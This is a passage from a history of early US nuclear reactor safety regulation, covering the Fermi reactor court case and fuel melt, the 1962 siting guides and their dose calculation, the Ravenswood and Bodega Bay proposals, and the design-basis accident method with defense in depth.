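The AEC confirmed the permit in May 1959, after a review during which construction had continued. It conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a large release, but it was reasonably sure that research would settle the question either way before the plant was due to operate.

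In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for the unions by two votes to one. The majority held that the AEC had to be as sure of a plant's safety when it allowed construction as when it allowed operation. It added that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many people. The ruling threatened every provisional permit the AEC had issued, and the government appealed.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

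The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. It ruled only on how certain the AEC had to be about safety before issuing a construction permit, not on whether the reactor was safe.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion began with the 1954 Act, which clearly required the AEC to find, before a plant operated, that it would adequately protect the public. The Act did not say what the agency had to find before construction. Regulation 50.35 did require a safety finding then, but only about the "general type" of reactor and on incomplete information, so Brennan concluded that Congress and the AEC must have meant it to be less definite than the finding before operation. He thought this sensible for machines that were "fast-developing and fast-changing", since engineers might solve a problem during construction. He also found nothing in the Act about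 "compelling reasons".

The majority gave weight to the fact that the Joint Committee had known about the AEC's procedure for years and had never proposed a change. Mazuzan and Walker's account weakens that argument. They report that Anderson had complained to the government's lawyer, Archibald Cox, that the committee had held back its criticism only because the case was before the courts.

The unions' strongest practical argument, made by Sigal, was that the company's expected investment of about $43 million would put irresistible pressure on the AEC to let the plant run. Brennan answered that the law forbade the AEC to consider the investment. The company was building at its own risk and might never get a license. Industry had understood this from the start. In 1954, a representative of the group that later became the Power Reactor Development Company told Congress that it was unfair to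 let a firm build a plant and then refuse it permission to use it. Congress left the provision unchanged.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, did not believe the rule would hold up in practice. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. The agency would also want to protect its reputation, since no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He concluded that Congress had meant the AEC to settle the safety question first, and called the majority's approach "light-hearted."

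Making designers wait for every experiment would have deprived them of the lessons that come from building, and a reactor without fuel posed no radiation danger. The company had also agreed to raise the power in stages, with an AEC review at each. But Douglas was right that some choices became almost impossible to reverse once construction began. At the second step the AEC could demand new equipment or a lower power limit, but it could not move the plant away from Detroit. The most cautious members of the Safeguards Committee had wanted the first such reactor to be somewhere remote.

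### The fuel melts

The Fermi reactor started its first chain reaction in August 1963. The AEC limited it to one megawatt of heat until December 1965, then raised the limit to 200. On October 5, 1966, operators were slowly raising the power, still well below that limit, when radiation alarms went off and they shut the reactor down. Part of the fuel had melted.

Investigators took a long time to find the cause. A zirconium plate had broken loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel, and the flowing sodium had carried it against the openings through which coolant reached the fuel. Two fuel assemblies overheated and partly melted. The plant released no abnormal amount of radioactivity to its surroundings.

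The plate was part of the lining of a cone that the designers had installed to spread out molten fuel and stop it from collecting into a critical mass, one of the dangers the Safeguards Committee had raised in 1956. The temperature coefficient, which had taken up much of the argument, had nothing to do with the accident. Brooks had predicted this kind of surprise in a small detail.

The accident is therefore poor evidence that the AEC should have refused the construction permit. Even a much stricter review in 1956 would probably have missed a loose plate in a reactor whose design was unfinished. The best chances to catch it came later, during construction and before the AEC licensed the reactor to run at higher power. A prototype in the desert would have revealed the flaw far from any city, but only if it had contained the same plate.

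The small release also does not show that the AEC had been right. The operators caught the problem when two assemblies had been damaged, and because the power was being raised in stages, the core held less heat than it would have at the limit. The vessel held, so the containment building was never exposed to anything like the explosion it was designed for. The accident therefore did not show whether the building would survive a molten core falling together, which the committee had asked in 1956.

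The company restarted the reactor in 1970 and decided in 1972 to close it for good.

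## 1958 to 1967: A siting rule, and the attempt to build reactors in cities

In 1958 the Rural Cooperative Power Association wanted to build a small reactor near the growing town of Elk River, Minnesota, and sent the AEC a calculation of its own worst accident. It assumed that the whole core melted and released all its radioactive iodine into the containment building, which then leaked at its specified rate. Someone who stood at the edge of the exclusion area for eight hours, in the path of the leaking gas, would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for the harm done to the body. The thyroid gland collects iodine, including the radioactive kind.)

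The AEC's staff and the Safeguards Committee agreed that accepting this figure "may imply approval of a standard which is much too high". But the AEC had no standard for public radiation doses in an accident. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the reviewers looked for design changes and research that might lower the estimate, then recommended approval if the containment met its leak rate and the association acquired some neighboring state land. The committee admitted it had relaxed its usual practice on distance.

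That October the commissioners asked the committee how its treatment of Elk River compared with three earlier approvals. The members found the question hard to answer. They had never analyzed how probable the maximum credible accident was. In one version of the Elk River accident, 25 people would receive up to 4,800 rem, and a subcommittee met in New York in November to discuss whether that was acceptable. Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, said he would worry about anyone receiving more than 25 rem to the whole body or 200 to the thyroid over eight hours. The subcommittee's chairman, Kenneth Osborn, wondered whether so wide a margin would mean "overprotection in this industry".

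### From a rule to a guide

Beck and Harold Price, the head of licensing, wanted published criteria. In early 1959 a Safeguards Committee subcommittee proposed a formula that would use a plant's power, its containment, the weather and the population to estimate the total radiation dose to everyone nearby. Beck thought a sound formula would take too long to develop, and someone would still have to decide how large a total was tolerable. His own list of factors went out for public comment that May. It suggested an exclusion distance of a quarter of a mile for small reactors and half to three-quarters of a mile for larger ones, and it suggested siting large reactors 10 to 20 miles from big cities.

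Industry disliked both the numbers and the wording of the proposal. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison, which was building the Dresden plant, asked whether Dresden counted as a large reactor. He said it did in 1959 but would look small beside a 500-megawatt plant. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison feared that fixed numbers would soon be out of date and hold back progress. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

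The AEC tried again to produce written siting criteria because judging each case separately also caused problems. Officials in Jamestown, New York, had discussed a small reactor with the agency in 1959, and it informally turned down their site. The officials complained that it was applying requirements that had not existed when they began. Their congressman attended the Joint Committee's hearings in April 1960, where AEC chairman John McCone promised written criteria.

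Beck's staff and the Safeguards Committee first had to decide which accident to plan for. Assuming the worst conceivable one would rule out every site within hundreds of miles of a city, while assuming that every safety device worked as designed would rule out none. They compromised on the maximum credible accident, which they now defined as the worst release that a single equipment failure or operator error could cause. In a water-cooled reactor this was the complete break of a large coolant pipe, followed by melting of the fuel. They also assumed that the containment building would hold.

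The committee accepted this reasoning but objected to putting Beck's numbers into a regulation. Its chairman, Leslie Silverman, wrote that nobody could prove them by experiment, and the committee feared that they would give the public an unwarranted impression of certainty. It suggested that Beck publish them in technical journals as one expert's opinion. Beck replied that the existing process was entirely subjective, and that published numbers would encourage applicants to "beat the system" by doing research to show that their reactors were safer than the numbers implied.

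They compromised by calling the document a guide. The Atomic Energy Commission published the draft in *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961). It had three objectives: a credible accident should not seriously injure anyone off the site, a worse accident should not kill a catastrophic number of people, and the total dose to large populations should be low. But the guides gave no figures for a catastrophic number of deaths or a low total dose.

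Most of the 34 formal comments supported having some guidance. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge challenged the thyroid limit of 300 rem, compared with 25 for the whole body. He pointed out that radiation experts set workers' thyroid and whole-body limits at a ratio of six to one, which would make the thyroid limit 150 rem. The AEC's own director of biology and medicine, Charles Dunham, had told the Safeguards Committee that there was no generally accepted figure for an emergency dose to the thyroid. The AEC kept the 300 rem limit, which Mazuzan and Walker call completely arbitrary.

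Industry objected most to a sample calculation in the appendix, which it feared would become a requirement. The AEC removed the calculation and published it separately. The commissioners approved the guides in March 1962, and the guides took effect that summer as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100).

### Three distances

The text in the Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962) required an applicant to assume a major release of fission products into the containment building and work out three distances:

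- The exclusion area, as under the 1948 formula, is land that the plant's owner controls, and normally nobody lives there. It must be large enough that a person standing at its edge for the first two hours after the release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. It must have few enough residents that the authorities could probably evacuate or shelter them in time. The same two dose limits apply at its outer edge, but to someone who stays there for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass.
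- The population center distance runs from the reactor to the edge of the nearest densely populated place with more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the radius of the low population zone, and perhaps more for a very large city.

The third distance was a precaution against an accident worse than the calculated one, because evacuating a large town might not be feasible. Industry reviewers pointed out that the factor of one and a third had no technical basis.

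The AEC called 25 and 300 rem "reference values" and denied that they were acceptable doses for the public. It took 25 rem from a recommendation on the emergency dose that a radiation worker could receive once in a lifetime. An applicant could use the two figures to test the consequences of an accident only if such an accident was extremely unlikely, but the guides left that probability to judgment and did not require anyone to calculate it.

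Applicants could also argue for other approaches, and a site with "unfavorable physical characteristics" might still pass if the plant had enough extra safety equipment.

### The calculation, step by step

The sample calculation came out as technical report TID-14844. In it DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, assumed a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. For a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, they put the edge of the low population zone at 10.3 miles. The thyroid dose there works out as follows:

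1. After long operation the core holds about 25 million curies of iodine-131, the form of iodine that accounts for most of the dose.
2. Half of it escapes into the containment building. Half of that sticks to walls and equipment, which leaves 6.3 million curies in the air.
3. The building leaks 0.1% of its air per day. Iodine-131 decays at about 8.6% per day, so most of it decays before it can get out. The share that escapes is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.086), or about 1.15%, which is 72,000 curies.
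4. The wind carries this straight toward one person. The amount that the person inhales, in curies, is:

   A = R × Q / (π × u × 0.014 × d^1.5)

The amount of iodine-131 a person inhales, in curies, is A = R × Q / (π × u × 0.014 × d^1.5). R is the breathing rate (0.000232 cubic meters per second), Q is the 72,000 curies released, u is the wind speed (one meter per second) and d is the distance in meters. The term 0.014 × d^1.5 describes how the cloud spreads sideways and upward in calm, stable air. At 10.3 miles, or 16,600 meters, A is about 0.00018 curies. Each curie inhaled gives the thyroid about 1.5 million rem, so the dose is about 260 rem. Other isotopes of iodine bring it to nearly 290, just under the limit.

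Multiplying 10.3 miles by one and a third gives a population center distance of 13.7 miles. A similar calculation for the first two hours puts the edge of the exclusion area at 0.67 miles. The 1948 formula, which assumed no containment, would have excluded everyone within ten miles.

The dose is proportional to the reactor's output and inversely proportional to d^1.5, so the radius of the low population zone grows with the two-thirds power of output. Doubling the output raises the radius by 59% and the area by a factor of 2.5. For the 1,500-megawatt reactor at the top of the report's table, the three distances were 0.88, 13.3 and 17.7 miles.

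DiNunno and colleagues were open about how much of this they had chosen. They estimated how far most of their assumptions might overstate the danger:

| Input | Value used | Basis | Possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine in the core | 25,000 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt | Calculated from measured fission yields and decay rates | Small |
| Release into the building | All the noble gases (such as xenon), half the iodine, 1% of the solids | Assumed | Not known |
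| Iodine that stays in the air | Half | Assumed, ignoring sprays and filters | 1.5 to 5 times, or far more with sprays and filters |
| Leak rate | 0.1% a day, without slowing as pressure falls | Assumed; an applicant had to use a rate it could demonstrate | 5 to 10 times |
| Wind direction | Never changes | Chosen to be pessimistic | 2 to 50 times |
| Spread of the cloud | Still, stable air | Formula checked in field trials, weather chosen to be pessimistic | 5 to 1,000 times in the weather that most sites have about 75% of the time |

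If the last three effects are independent, even the lowest estimates for each together make the calculated dose 50 times too high in ordinary weather. But the paper also listed conditions that would make it too low. The total release into the building could in theory be six times larger than assumed, and the release of long-lived material 99 times larger. If the containment failed at the start, the paper said, the consequences would rise by "many orders of magnitude".

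At a leak rate of 0.1% a day, the containment building loses only one part in 12,000 of its air in two hours. If it broke open and emptied in that time, the thyroid dose at the edge of the exclusion area could be up to 12,000 times higher. The dose calculation used pessimistic assumptions about wind and weather, but it depended much more on the assumption that the containment would hold, which was not pessimistic. By the late 1960s the AEC's advisers doubted that a containment could survive the melting of a large core.

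DiNunno and colleagues also tested the method against 15 reactors that companies had proposed or the AEC had authorized. Dresden's calculated exclusion distance of 0.50 miles matched the actual one. For the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the calculated distance was 0.31 miles and the actual distance was 0.75. At five of the plants, at least one actual distance was shorter than the calculated one. Consolidated Edison's Indian Point, for example, had 0.30 miles against a calculated 0.48.

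The close match is weak evidence that the distances were safe. The method was offered because its results roughly agreed with existing practice, so it mostly put the AEC's past judgments into a form that others could check and apply. This helped applicants choose sites, but if the earlier judgments had been too lenient, the rule would be too.

### Ravenswood

On December 10, 1962, a few months after the guides took effect, Consolidated Edison applied to build a 1,000-megawatt plant at Ravenswood in Queens, New York. It would be the largest power reactor in the world. The site was on the East River, about a mile and a half from the United Nations. Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom* that the company wanted to avoid transmission lines, which cost it about $3 million a mile in the city because many had to go underground. A nuclear plant would also cause less air pollution than an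 oil-fired one and would keep running through a coal strike.

For a reactor of this power, the sample calculation gave an exclusion distance of one mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population center distance of 21.5 miles. The actual exclusion area would have measured 675 by 550 feet. About five million people were within five miles during the day and three million at night. Within half a mile, there were 28,000 people during the day.

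The company therefore had to make up for all the missing distance with equipment. It proposed a containment of two steel shells, each a quarter of an inch thick, set two feet apart with porous concrete between them and surrounded by five and a half feet of reinforced concrete. Pumps would keep the pressure between the shells below that of the outside air and pump any leakage back inside the inner shell. Sprays would lower the pressure inside the containment, and two independent systems would put water back on the core. The company maintained that nothing would escape even if the entire core melted.

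The formula in TID-14844 gives a rough idea of what this equipment had to achieve. The calculation called for a distance of 16.5 miles to meet the thyroid limit for the whole accident, but with the reactor at the center of the site, the nearest boundaries would be about 300 feet away. Meeting the limit there would have required cutting the iodine release by a factor of about 5,000. The formula is crude at such short range, but no reasonable correction would make that reduction easy to achieve.

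Many people in Queens opposed the plant. At a meeting in a church hall in February 1963, about 250 to 300 residents applauded speakers who attacked it, and a city councilman introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors from New York. In April David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the Joint Committee that if he lived in Queens he would consider the reactor "very risky business". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman at the time, replied in a speech that he would live next door to a plant built under the AEC's rules. Lilienthal accused him of prejudging the Ravenswood application.

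The AEC's staff had meanwhile examined the containment first, because the plant could not pass without it. A computer study indicated that the design would exceed the dose limits even if all the safety equipment worked. In a draft report, the staff said the problem of demonstrating "a guaranteed essentially zero release" appeared "overwhelming". Members of the Safeguards Committee's subcommittee on Ravenswood thought that radioactive material could get past the double containment in many ways, and that even a very small release might be intolerable in Queens.

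The staff told the company informally that the site would probably be unacceptable. On January 3, 1964, Consolidated Edison withdrew its application, saying it could buy hydroelectric power from Canada more cheaply. A member of the Safeguards Committee noted that this contradicted the company's earlier argument about transmission costs, since the Canadian power would also have to reach the middle of the city. Walker thinks the reviewers' doubts played a major and perhaps decisive part in the withdrawal. Because the company withdrew, the AEC never had to rule on whether a city was an acceptable place for a reactor.

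### Bodega Bay

The AEC was also considering an application from Pacific Gas and Electric for a reactor on Bodega Head, on the California coast north of San Francisco. Few people lived nearby, but the site lay beside the San Andreas fault zone, the source of the 1906 earthquake.

The guides dealt with earthquakes in two sentences. A plant should meet the building standards for areas with a similar earthquake history, and it should not be within a quarter of a mile of the surface trace of a known active fault. The 1961 draft had set the distance at "1/4 to 1/2 mile". Neither distance would protect a plant from a fault that geologists had missed. In 1963 geologists found a fault in the shaft that the company had dug for the reactor.

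Nobody could say whether that fault would move during the plant's lifetime, or how far. The company proposed a building that could shift on a layer of sand if the rock beneath it moved. In October 1964 the Safeguards Committee concluded that the plant would be acceptable with this design. The AEC's staff disagreed because nobody had tested the method on anything like a reactor. The company withdrew within days.

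The dispute also exposed a gap in the siting calculation. TID-14844 assumed that a pipe broke while the containment stayed intact, which is reasonable if the pipe fails because of a flaw in the metal. But an earthquake could break the pipe, crack the containment and cut power to the emergency pumps at once. Engineers later called this a common-cause failure. Adding safeguards helps much less if one event can disable all of them. Keeping the reactor far from a city would still limit how many people such an accident harmed.

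### The unwritten limit on cities

In January 1965 Boston Edison told the AEC it wanted to build a 600-megawatt reactor at its Edgar site in Weymouth, Massachusetts, nine miles from the center of Boston. A million people lived within ten miles. Price's staff thought the company would produce a design that met the dose limits on paper. If it did, the AEC would have to decide whether to trust safety equipment in a crowded area before anyone had experience with it elsewhere.

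The staff drafted a policy statement that would have kept large cities off limits. Beck told the commissioners it would keep large reactors out of cities at least until the 1970s. When they asked how long it would take to gain enough operating experience, the staff estimated about ten years, but Commissioner James Ramey thought four or five might be enough. The AEC's own reactor development division called a ban "unrealistic" and warned that it would harm public confidence in reactors. The Safeguards Committee also opposed a ban, although its draft report said reactors in cities should closely copy designs with a good record elsewhere.

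The Price-Anderson insurance law made a public decision awkward as well. If the AEC declared reactors safe enough for cities, Congress might ask why their owners still needed government insurance. A ban on city reactors would suggest that reactors were not safe. The commissioners refused to adopt a general policy and told the staff to go on judging each case.

Harland Forbes, Consolidated Edison's chairman, had made the industry's best argument during the Ravenswood dispute. "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," he said, whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million. In 1966 a Westinghouse manager similarly said that safety mattered just as much at a remote plant as at one in a city. They were right that people in the country deserved as much protection as people in cities.

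But Forbes treated a plant as either safe or unsafe, and nobody could show that a plant was safe. If the equipment has an unknown chance of failing, the number of people nearby matters a great deal. The staff argued that the authorities could evacuate hundreds or even thousands of people but not millions. A small release in open country would also thin out before it reached many people, while in a city it would reach them almost at once.

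Besides helping in accidents that nobody had foreseen, distance had other advantages over equipment. It needed no power supply or operator. Reviewers could verify it on a map, whereas testing sprays and filters under the conditions of a real core melt was much harder. It was also largely independent of the plant's other safeguards, because a design error that disabled two cooling systems would not change the distance to the nearest town.

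It was less clear how much distance would help in the worst accidents. The staff assumed that the probable consequences of a major accident would be no smaller at a site 20 or 30 miles from a city than inside it. It was more concerned about smaller releases, which it thought more likely. Towns could also grow toward a plant after the AEC approved it, and to guard against this the guides required only enough isolation to avoid an immediate problem.

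In practice the staff got most of what it wanted. In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told Boston Edison that he would not approve the Edgar site until there was more experience with the safety equipment. He added that nobody at the agency wanted to say officially that large reactors in cities were unacceptable. The company moved its project to Plymouth.

Consolidated Edison had meanwhile applied to build a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. The AEC approved it after Westinghouse added several safety systems. The staff then agreed informally to oppose any large reactor at a site with more people around it than Indian Point had. It soon used this limit against a New Jersey utility that wanted to build at Burlington, 17 miles from Philadelphia, and the utility moved the project to a rural township farther south.

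The staff did not apply the limit strictly. In the summer of 1967 Commonwealth Edison applied to build two 1,040-megawatt reactors at Zion, Illinois, between Chicago and Milwaukee. About 200,000 people lived within ten miles of the site, compared with about 155,000 around Indian Point. The staff considered the two sites comparable and approved Zion on the condition that the company add charcoal filters to remove iodine from the air in the containment building. The staff then used both sites as the benchmark for new applications.

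## The 1960s review: Design-basis accidents, safety margins and layers of defense

A company that wanted to build a nuclear plant in 1964 sent the AEC a preliminary hazards summary report. According to Walker, the AEC's licensing staff analyzed the whole design and usually found something incomplete or unsatisfactory. The fifteen members of the Safeguards Committee, who met for about three days a month, concentrated on novel features. The Geological Survey, the Weather Bureau and the Fish and Wildlife Service commented on their own subjects. A licensing board, made up of a hearing examiner and two technical experts, then held the public hearing. But no company went to a hearing if the staff opposed its application, so the staff and the company always agreed before the hearing began.

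The reviewers therefore settled the important questions before the hearing, mostly by analyzing assumed accidents. The concept of the maximum credible accident was evolving into that of the design-basis accident, a specified accident that a plant had to survive without harming the public, however unlikely it was. Wellock sums up the AEC's approach as three D's: design-basis accidents, deterministic design and defense in depth.

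### The largest pipe breaks

The most demanding design-basis accident was a loss of coolant from the largest pipe. The case below combines the assumptions that reviewers adopted over the second half of the 1960s, though not every plant of the period faced all of them. The illustrative plant produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, holds 250 metric tons of water at 310 °C under high pressure, and has a containment building of 60,000 cubic meters.

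The analyst starts by assuming that the largest pipe breaks completely, whatever the cause, and that water pours out of both ends. The analyst picks the largest because a smaller break would drain the reactor more slowly. A pipe with half the diameter has a quarter of the opening, so water would escape at roughly a quarter of the rate.

Water at 310 °C stays liquid only under pressure, so when the pressure collapses, about two-fifths of the water flashes into steam. Most of the water leaves the reactor vessel within the first minute. The chain reaction needs the water, so it stops, but decay heat continues. By McCullough and colleagues' 1955 formula, the decay heat is 132 megawatts after ten seconds and 93 megawatts after a minute.

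The analyst then assumes that outside power fails at the same moment. The plant's own generator has stopped with the reactor, so the electric pumps cannot run until emergency diesel generators start. To supply water in the meantime, many pressurized-water plants have tanks under gas pressure that empty into the vessel by themselves once the pressure there drops far enough.

Next, the analyst assumes that one active component fails. An active component is a part that has to start, stop or move, such as a pump, a valve or a diesel generator. The analyst tries each in turn and uses the failure that leaves the least cooling. Often it is the failure of a diesel generator, because every pump that depends on it stops too. A plant can pass only if it has a second set of equipment that can do the whole job alone.

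The analyst must show that what remains can keep the core covered. In the largest break, water leaves faster than any system can replace it, so the analyst must show instead that the core is covered again in time. Decay heat alone would warm the fuel and cladding of a core this size by two or three degrees Celsius every second, and heat already stored in the fuel pellets would warm the cladding faster at first. That leaves a few minutes at most. Once the vessel is full again, keeping the core covered is much easier because the systems only have to replace the water that boils away. Boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so 93 megawatts boils off 41 kilograms a second, falling to 18 after an hour.

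About 100 tons of steam would fill the containment building at roughly three atmospheres, and the heated air inside would add a little more than one. The walls must therefore withstand more than three atmospheres above the outside pressure until sprays and coolers condense the steam. The analyst also assumes a single failure in the sprays and coolers.

In the last step, the analyst calculates the dose at the edge of the site, using the leak rate and weather from the AEC's siting calculation. That calculation assumed that the fuel had melted, although the company had just shown that its emergency cooling would prevent this. The assumptions differed because the protection was layered. The cooling analysis assumed that the pipe had failed, and the dose analysis assumed that the cooling had failed too, but not the containment.

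### How the margins multiply

At almost every step, the analyst chose a value worse than the one they expected. The table uses illustrative factors to show how such choices might add up.

| Step | Pessimistic choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | The largest one breaks completely | Makes the accident faster; no single factor |
| Decay heat | 20% above the best estimate | 1.2 |
| Pump size | 25% more flow than the calculation requires | 1.25 |
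| Number of pumps | One of two fails | 2 |
| Iodine released from the fuel | Five times the best estimate | 5 |
| Leak rate of the building | Five times the best estimate | 5 |
| Weather | Dilutes the cloud five times less than usual | 5 |

The factors for cooling multiply to 3, so the plant would have three times the flow it needed if both pumps worked. The factors for the dose multiply to 125.

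It is harder to say how cautious a factor of 125 is. Suppose the analyst set each of the three dose inputs at five times its best estimate, and each has one chance in 20 of being worse than that. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The dose with one chance in 20 of being exceeded is then 5^√3, or about 16, times the best estimate. The analyst's dose, at 125 times the best estimate, would be too low in only about one in 450 accidents. But if the inputs tend to be worse than expected in the same accidents, it could be too low as often as once in 20. Reviewers in the 1960s knew neither how widely the inputs varied nor whether they were independent, so they could say that the result was pessimistic but not by how much.

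A margin also protects against errors only in the quantity it applies to. When scientists revised the AEC's worst-case accident study in 1964 and 1965, they imagined an accident in which someone had left a door in the containment building open. Multiplying the normal leak rate by five would not usefully account for an open door.

The assumptions rested on limited experiments. Stanley Szawlewicz, who headed the AEC's safety research branch, wrote in 1963 that engineers often designed equipment for controlling accidents "without full knowledge of the accident details". To find out how fission products escape from melting fuel, the national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven melted samples of no more than 30 grams. According to Walker, members of the Safeguards Committee doubted that these tests proved anything significant about a real reactor, and one called much of the research program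 a "man-sized boondoggle".

The AEC planned a much more realistic test, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in a 50-megawatt reactor with its own containment. Researchers would break an 18-inch pipe, delay the control rods, leave out the core sprays and let the core melt. The agency had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by July of that year it did not expect to run the meltdown test before April 1969. Meanwhile, companies were ordering plants many times larger, and the AEC was reviewing them using calculations that nobody had checked against a complete accident.

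The Safeguards Committee did not think every feature needed a full test. After the AEC's staff opposed the Bodega Bay reactor because nobody had tested its earthquake design, the committee argued in early 1965 that reviewers had to trust in "the laws of physics and in properly verified engineering principles". Engineers who build bridges and dams do much the same, but have a much longer record to draw on.

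### One failure at a time

Analysts had to assume that a component had failed because of the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. The AEC's 1965 draft of its General Design Criteria applied this rule to the systems that shut the reactor down. Wellock relates that the 1967 draft defined it clearly and extended it to emergency power, decay heat removal, and core and containment cooling.

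The criterion is based on the number of components, not their reliability. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core. If each fails once in 100 attempts to start and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If each fails once in ten attempts, both fail once in 100. The plant meets the criterion in either case. A plant with a single pump that failed once in 100,000 attempts would not meet it, although its cooling would be more reliable than that of either pair.

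Regulators had a practical reason to require two pumps rather than one extremely reliable pump. Nobody in the 1960s could have proved that a pump was that reliable, but it was easy to show that a plant had two. An NRC history of defense in depth gives the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all its power with four fairly reliable engines than with one, however much effort goes into perfecting it. The ship is safer still if the engines are of different types, since bad fuel could stop four identical diesels. The single-failure criterion by itself did not require backups to be of different types.

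In a 2005 letter to the NRC, the Safeguards Committee drew on decades of operating experience to assess the single-failure criterion. It said that searching for the worst single failure had made engineers study a design's weaknesses systematically, which had generally produced robust plants. But the criterion had not always made systems reliable enough. It did not cover multiple independent failures in the same accident, support-system failures, or common-cause failures.

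Support systems are easy to overlook. Two emergency pumps may have separate motors and pipes but rely on the same cooling water for their bearings, or on the same control signal. A careful analyst would treat the shared supply as a component and find the problem, but only after tracing the connection.

### Layers of defense

The Safeguards Committee and the AEC relied on several layers of protection before they called the practice "defense in depth". Wellock (2016) explains that the phrase came from the First World War, when French and German armies gave up trying to hold a single front line and built deep systems of trenches and strong points behind it. He traces its nuclear use to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1956 the AEC's acting chairman, Willard Libby, called the combination of a plant's location and its building "a vital second line of defense".

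Clifford Beck gave Congress's Joint Committee a fuller account in 1967. The NRC reproduces his list:

- **Prevention.** Good materials, careful construction, inspection, generous design margins and trained operators should make accidents rare. Beck considered this the most important line.
- **Protection systems.** If something goes wrong anyway, extra shutdown devices, emergency power and emergency cooling should stop it from becoming a major accident.
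- **Limiting the consequences.** If fission products escape from the fuel and the cooling system, the containment building, with its sprays, coolers and filters, should hold them.

Beck also counted the fuel as a physical barrier, along with the cladding, the cooling system and the containment, because uranium oxide is a ceramic that keeps most fission products inside the pellet unless it gets very hot. The remaining layer was distance from the public, though it offered less protection as companies applied for sites closer to cities.

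The same equipment could replace distance only if it almost never failed. Herbert Kouts, who chaired the Safeguards Committee, told AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg in 1964 that safeguards used to justify a closer site had to be "extraordinarily reliable" and meet the best engineering standards for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic.

Reviewers had good reasons to trust a containment building more than an emergency pump. The pump sits idle for years and must then start within seconds. It needs electricity, a correct signal, open valves and water, and it may have to run in steam and radiation that nobody could fully reproduce in a test. The containment building is already in place when an accident begins, and engineers can test it by pumping it full of air and measuring how much leaks out.

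But the containment building is not entirely passive. Pipes, cables and doors pass through its walls, and valves must close on many of the pipes in an accident. Robert Richards, a General Electric executive, mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief that the containment provided protection". General Electric had a commercial interest in the argument, because it wanted the AEC to accept more emergency cooling in place of stronger containments. The AEC refused. Beck replied that General Electric did not appreciate the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". He was right on this point, because an event that stopped every pump, like the earthquake that reviewers feared at Bodega Bay, would also stop the extra emergency cooling pumps.

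Nobody decided how many layers were enough, or how good each had to be. In 1969 an AEC-appointed study group endorsed defense in depth but noted questions about the balance between backup systems and the basic plant. It thought the greatest emphasis belonged on building a plant that ran reliably. Its concern was reasonable, since engineers who spend more time on backups have less time for the quality of the basic plant. When the NRC later reviewed about 60 years of documents, it found almost no guidance on how to judge whether a plant's defense in depth was adequate.

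### The case for and against the method

The method's main advantage was that it worked without failure data. It was also fairly easy to check, because a second engineer with the same assumptions should get the same answer. It also gave some protection against accidents nobody had thought of. A building strong enough to hold the steam from a break in the largest pipe can also hold the steam from a stuck valve or a cracked pump casing, whatever the cause.

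The process was easy to check but hard to predict. One observer compared a utility seeking a permit to a rider starting "a cross country race on a foggy night" on a course he had never seen. From one application to the next, the AEC could still ask for analysis of a new accident or for an extra safety system, and companies could not tell from the method when the agency would stop.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected in 1967 that the choice of accidents was arbitrary. He wanted regulators to consider the probability and consequences of a whole range of accidents. The AEC's successor, the NRC, itself wrote in its 1975 annual report that it assessed the last line of defense mainly with "arbitrarily assumed events".

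Defenders of the method could answer that the chosen accident did not need to be likely, because it served as a test load, like the heavy trucks that engineers park on a new bridge, and passing it showed general strength. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, gave another reason to keep the method. He thought nobody could yet be sure that probability calculations included every way a plant might fail, used models that matched real accidents, or relied on good enough failure rates. His doubts were justified at the time, but the AEC's own list of accidents was no more complete, and a test load shows strength only against the kinds of stress it applies.

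Without probabilities, the AEC also could not tell whether a safety margin was too large or too small. If a plant passed with three times the cooling it needed, the extra pumps might have been a waste of money, or they might have covered an error nobody had noticed. The usual defense of large margins was that too much margin cost the owner money, while too little could devastate a city. That is a good argument for caution, but it does not show how much margin to require. Extra margin can also do harm. If regulators require diesel generators to reach full power within seconds, because the largest pipe break allows no longer, the hard starts in regular tests may wear out the engines and make them less dependable in more common accidents that allow several minutes.

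Later regulators kept the assumed accident and used probabilities to adjust it. In 2005 the NRC proposed a "transition break size" for pipes, which it chose partly from historical estimates and expert opinion on how often pipes break. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all of them combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of probability for the rest. So the deterministic method was more than a stopgap for people without data.

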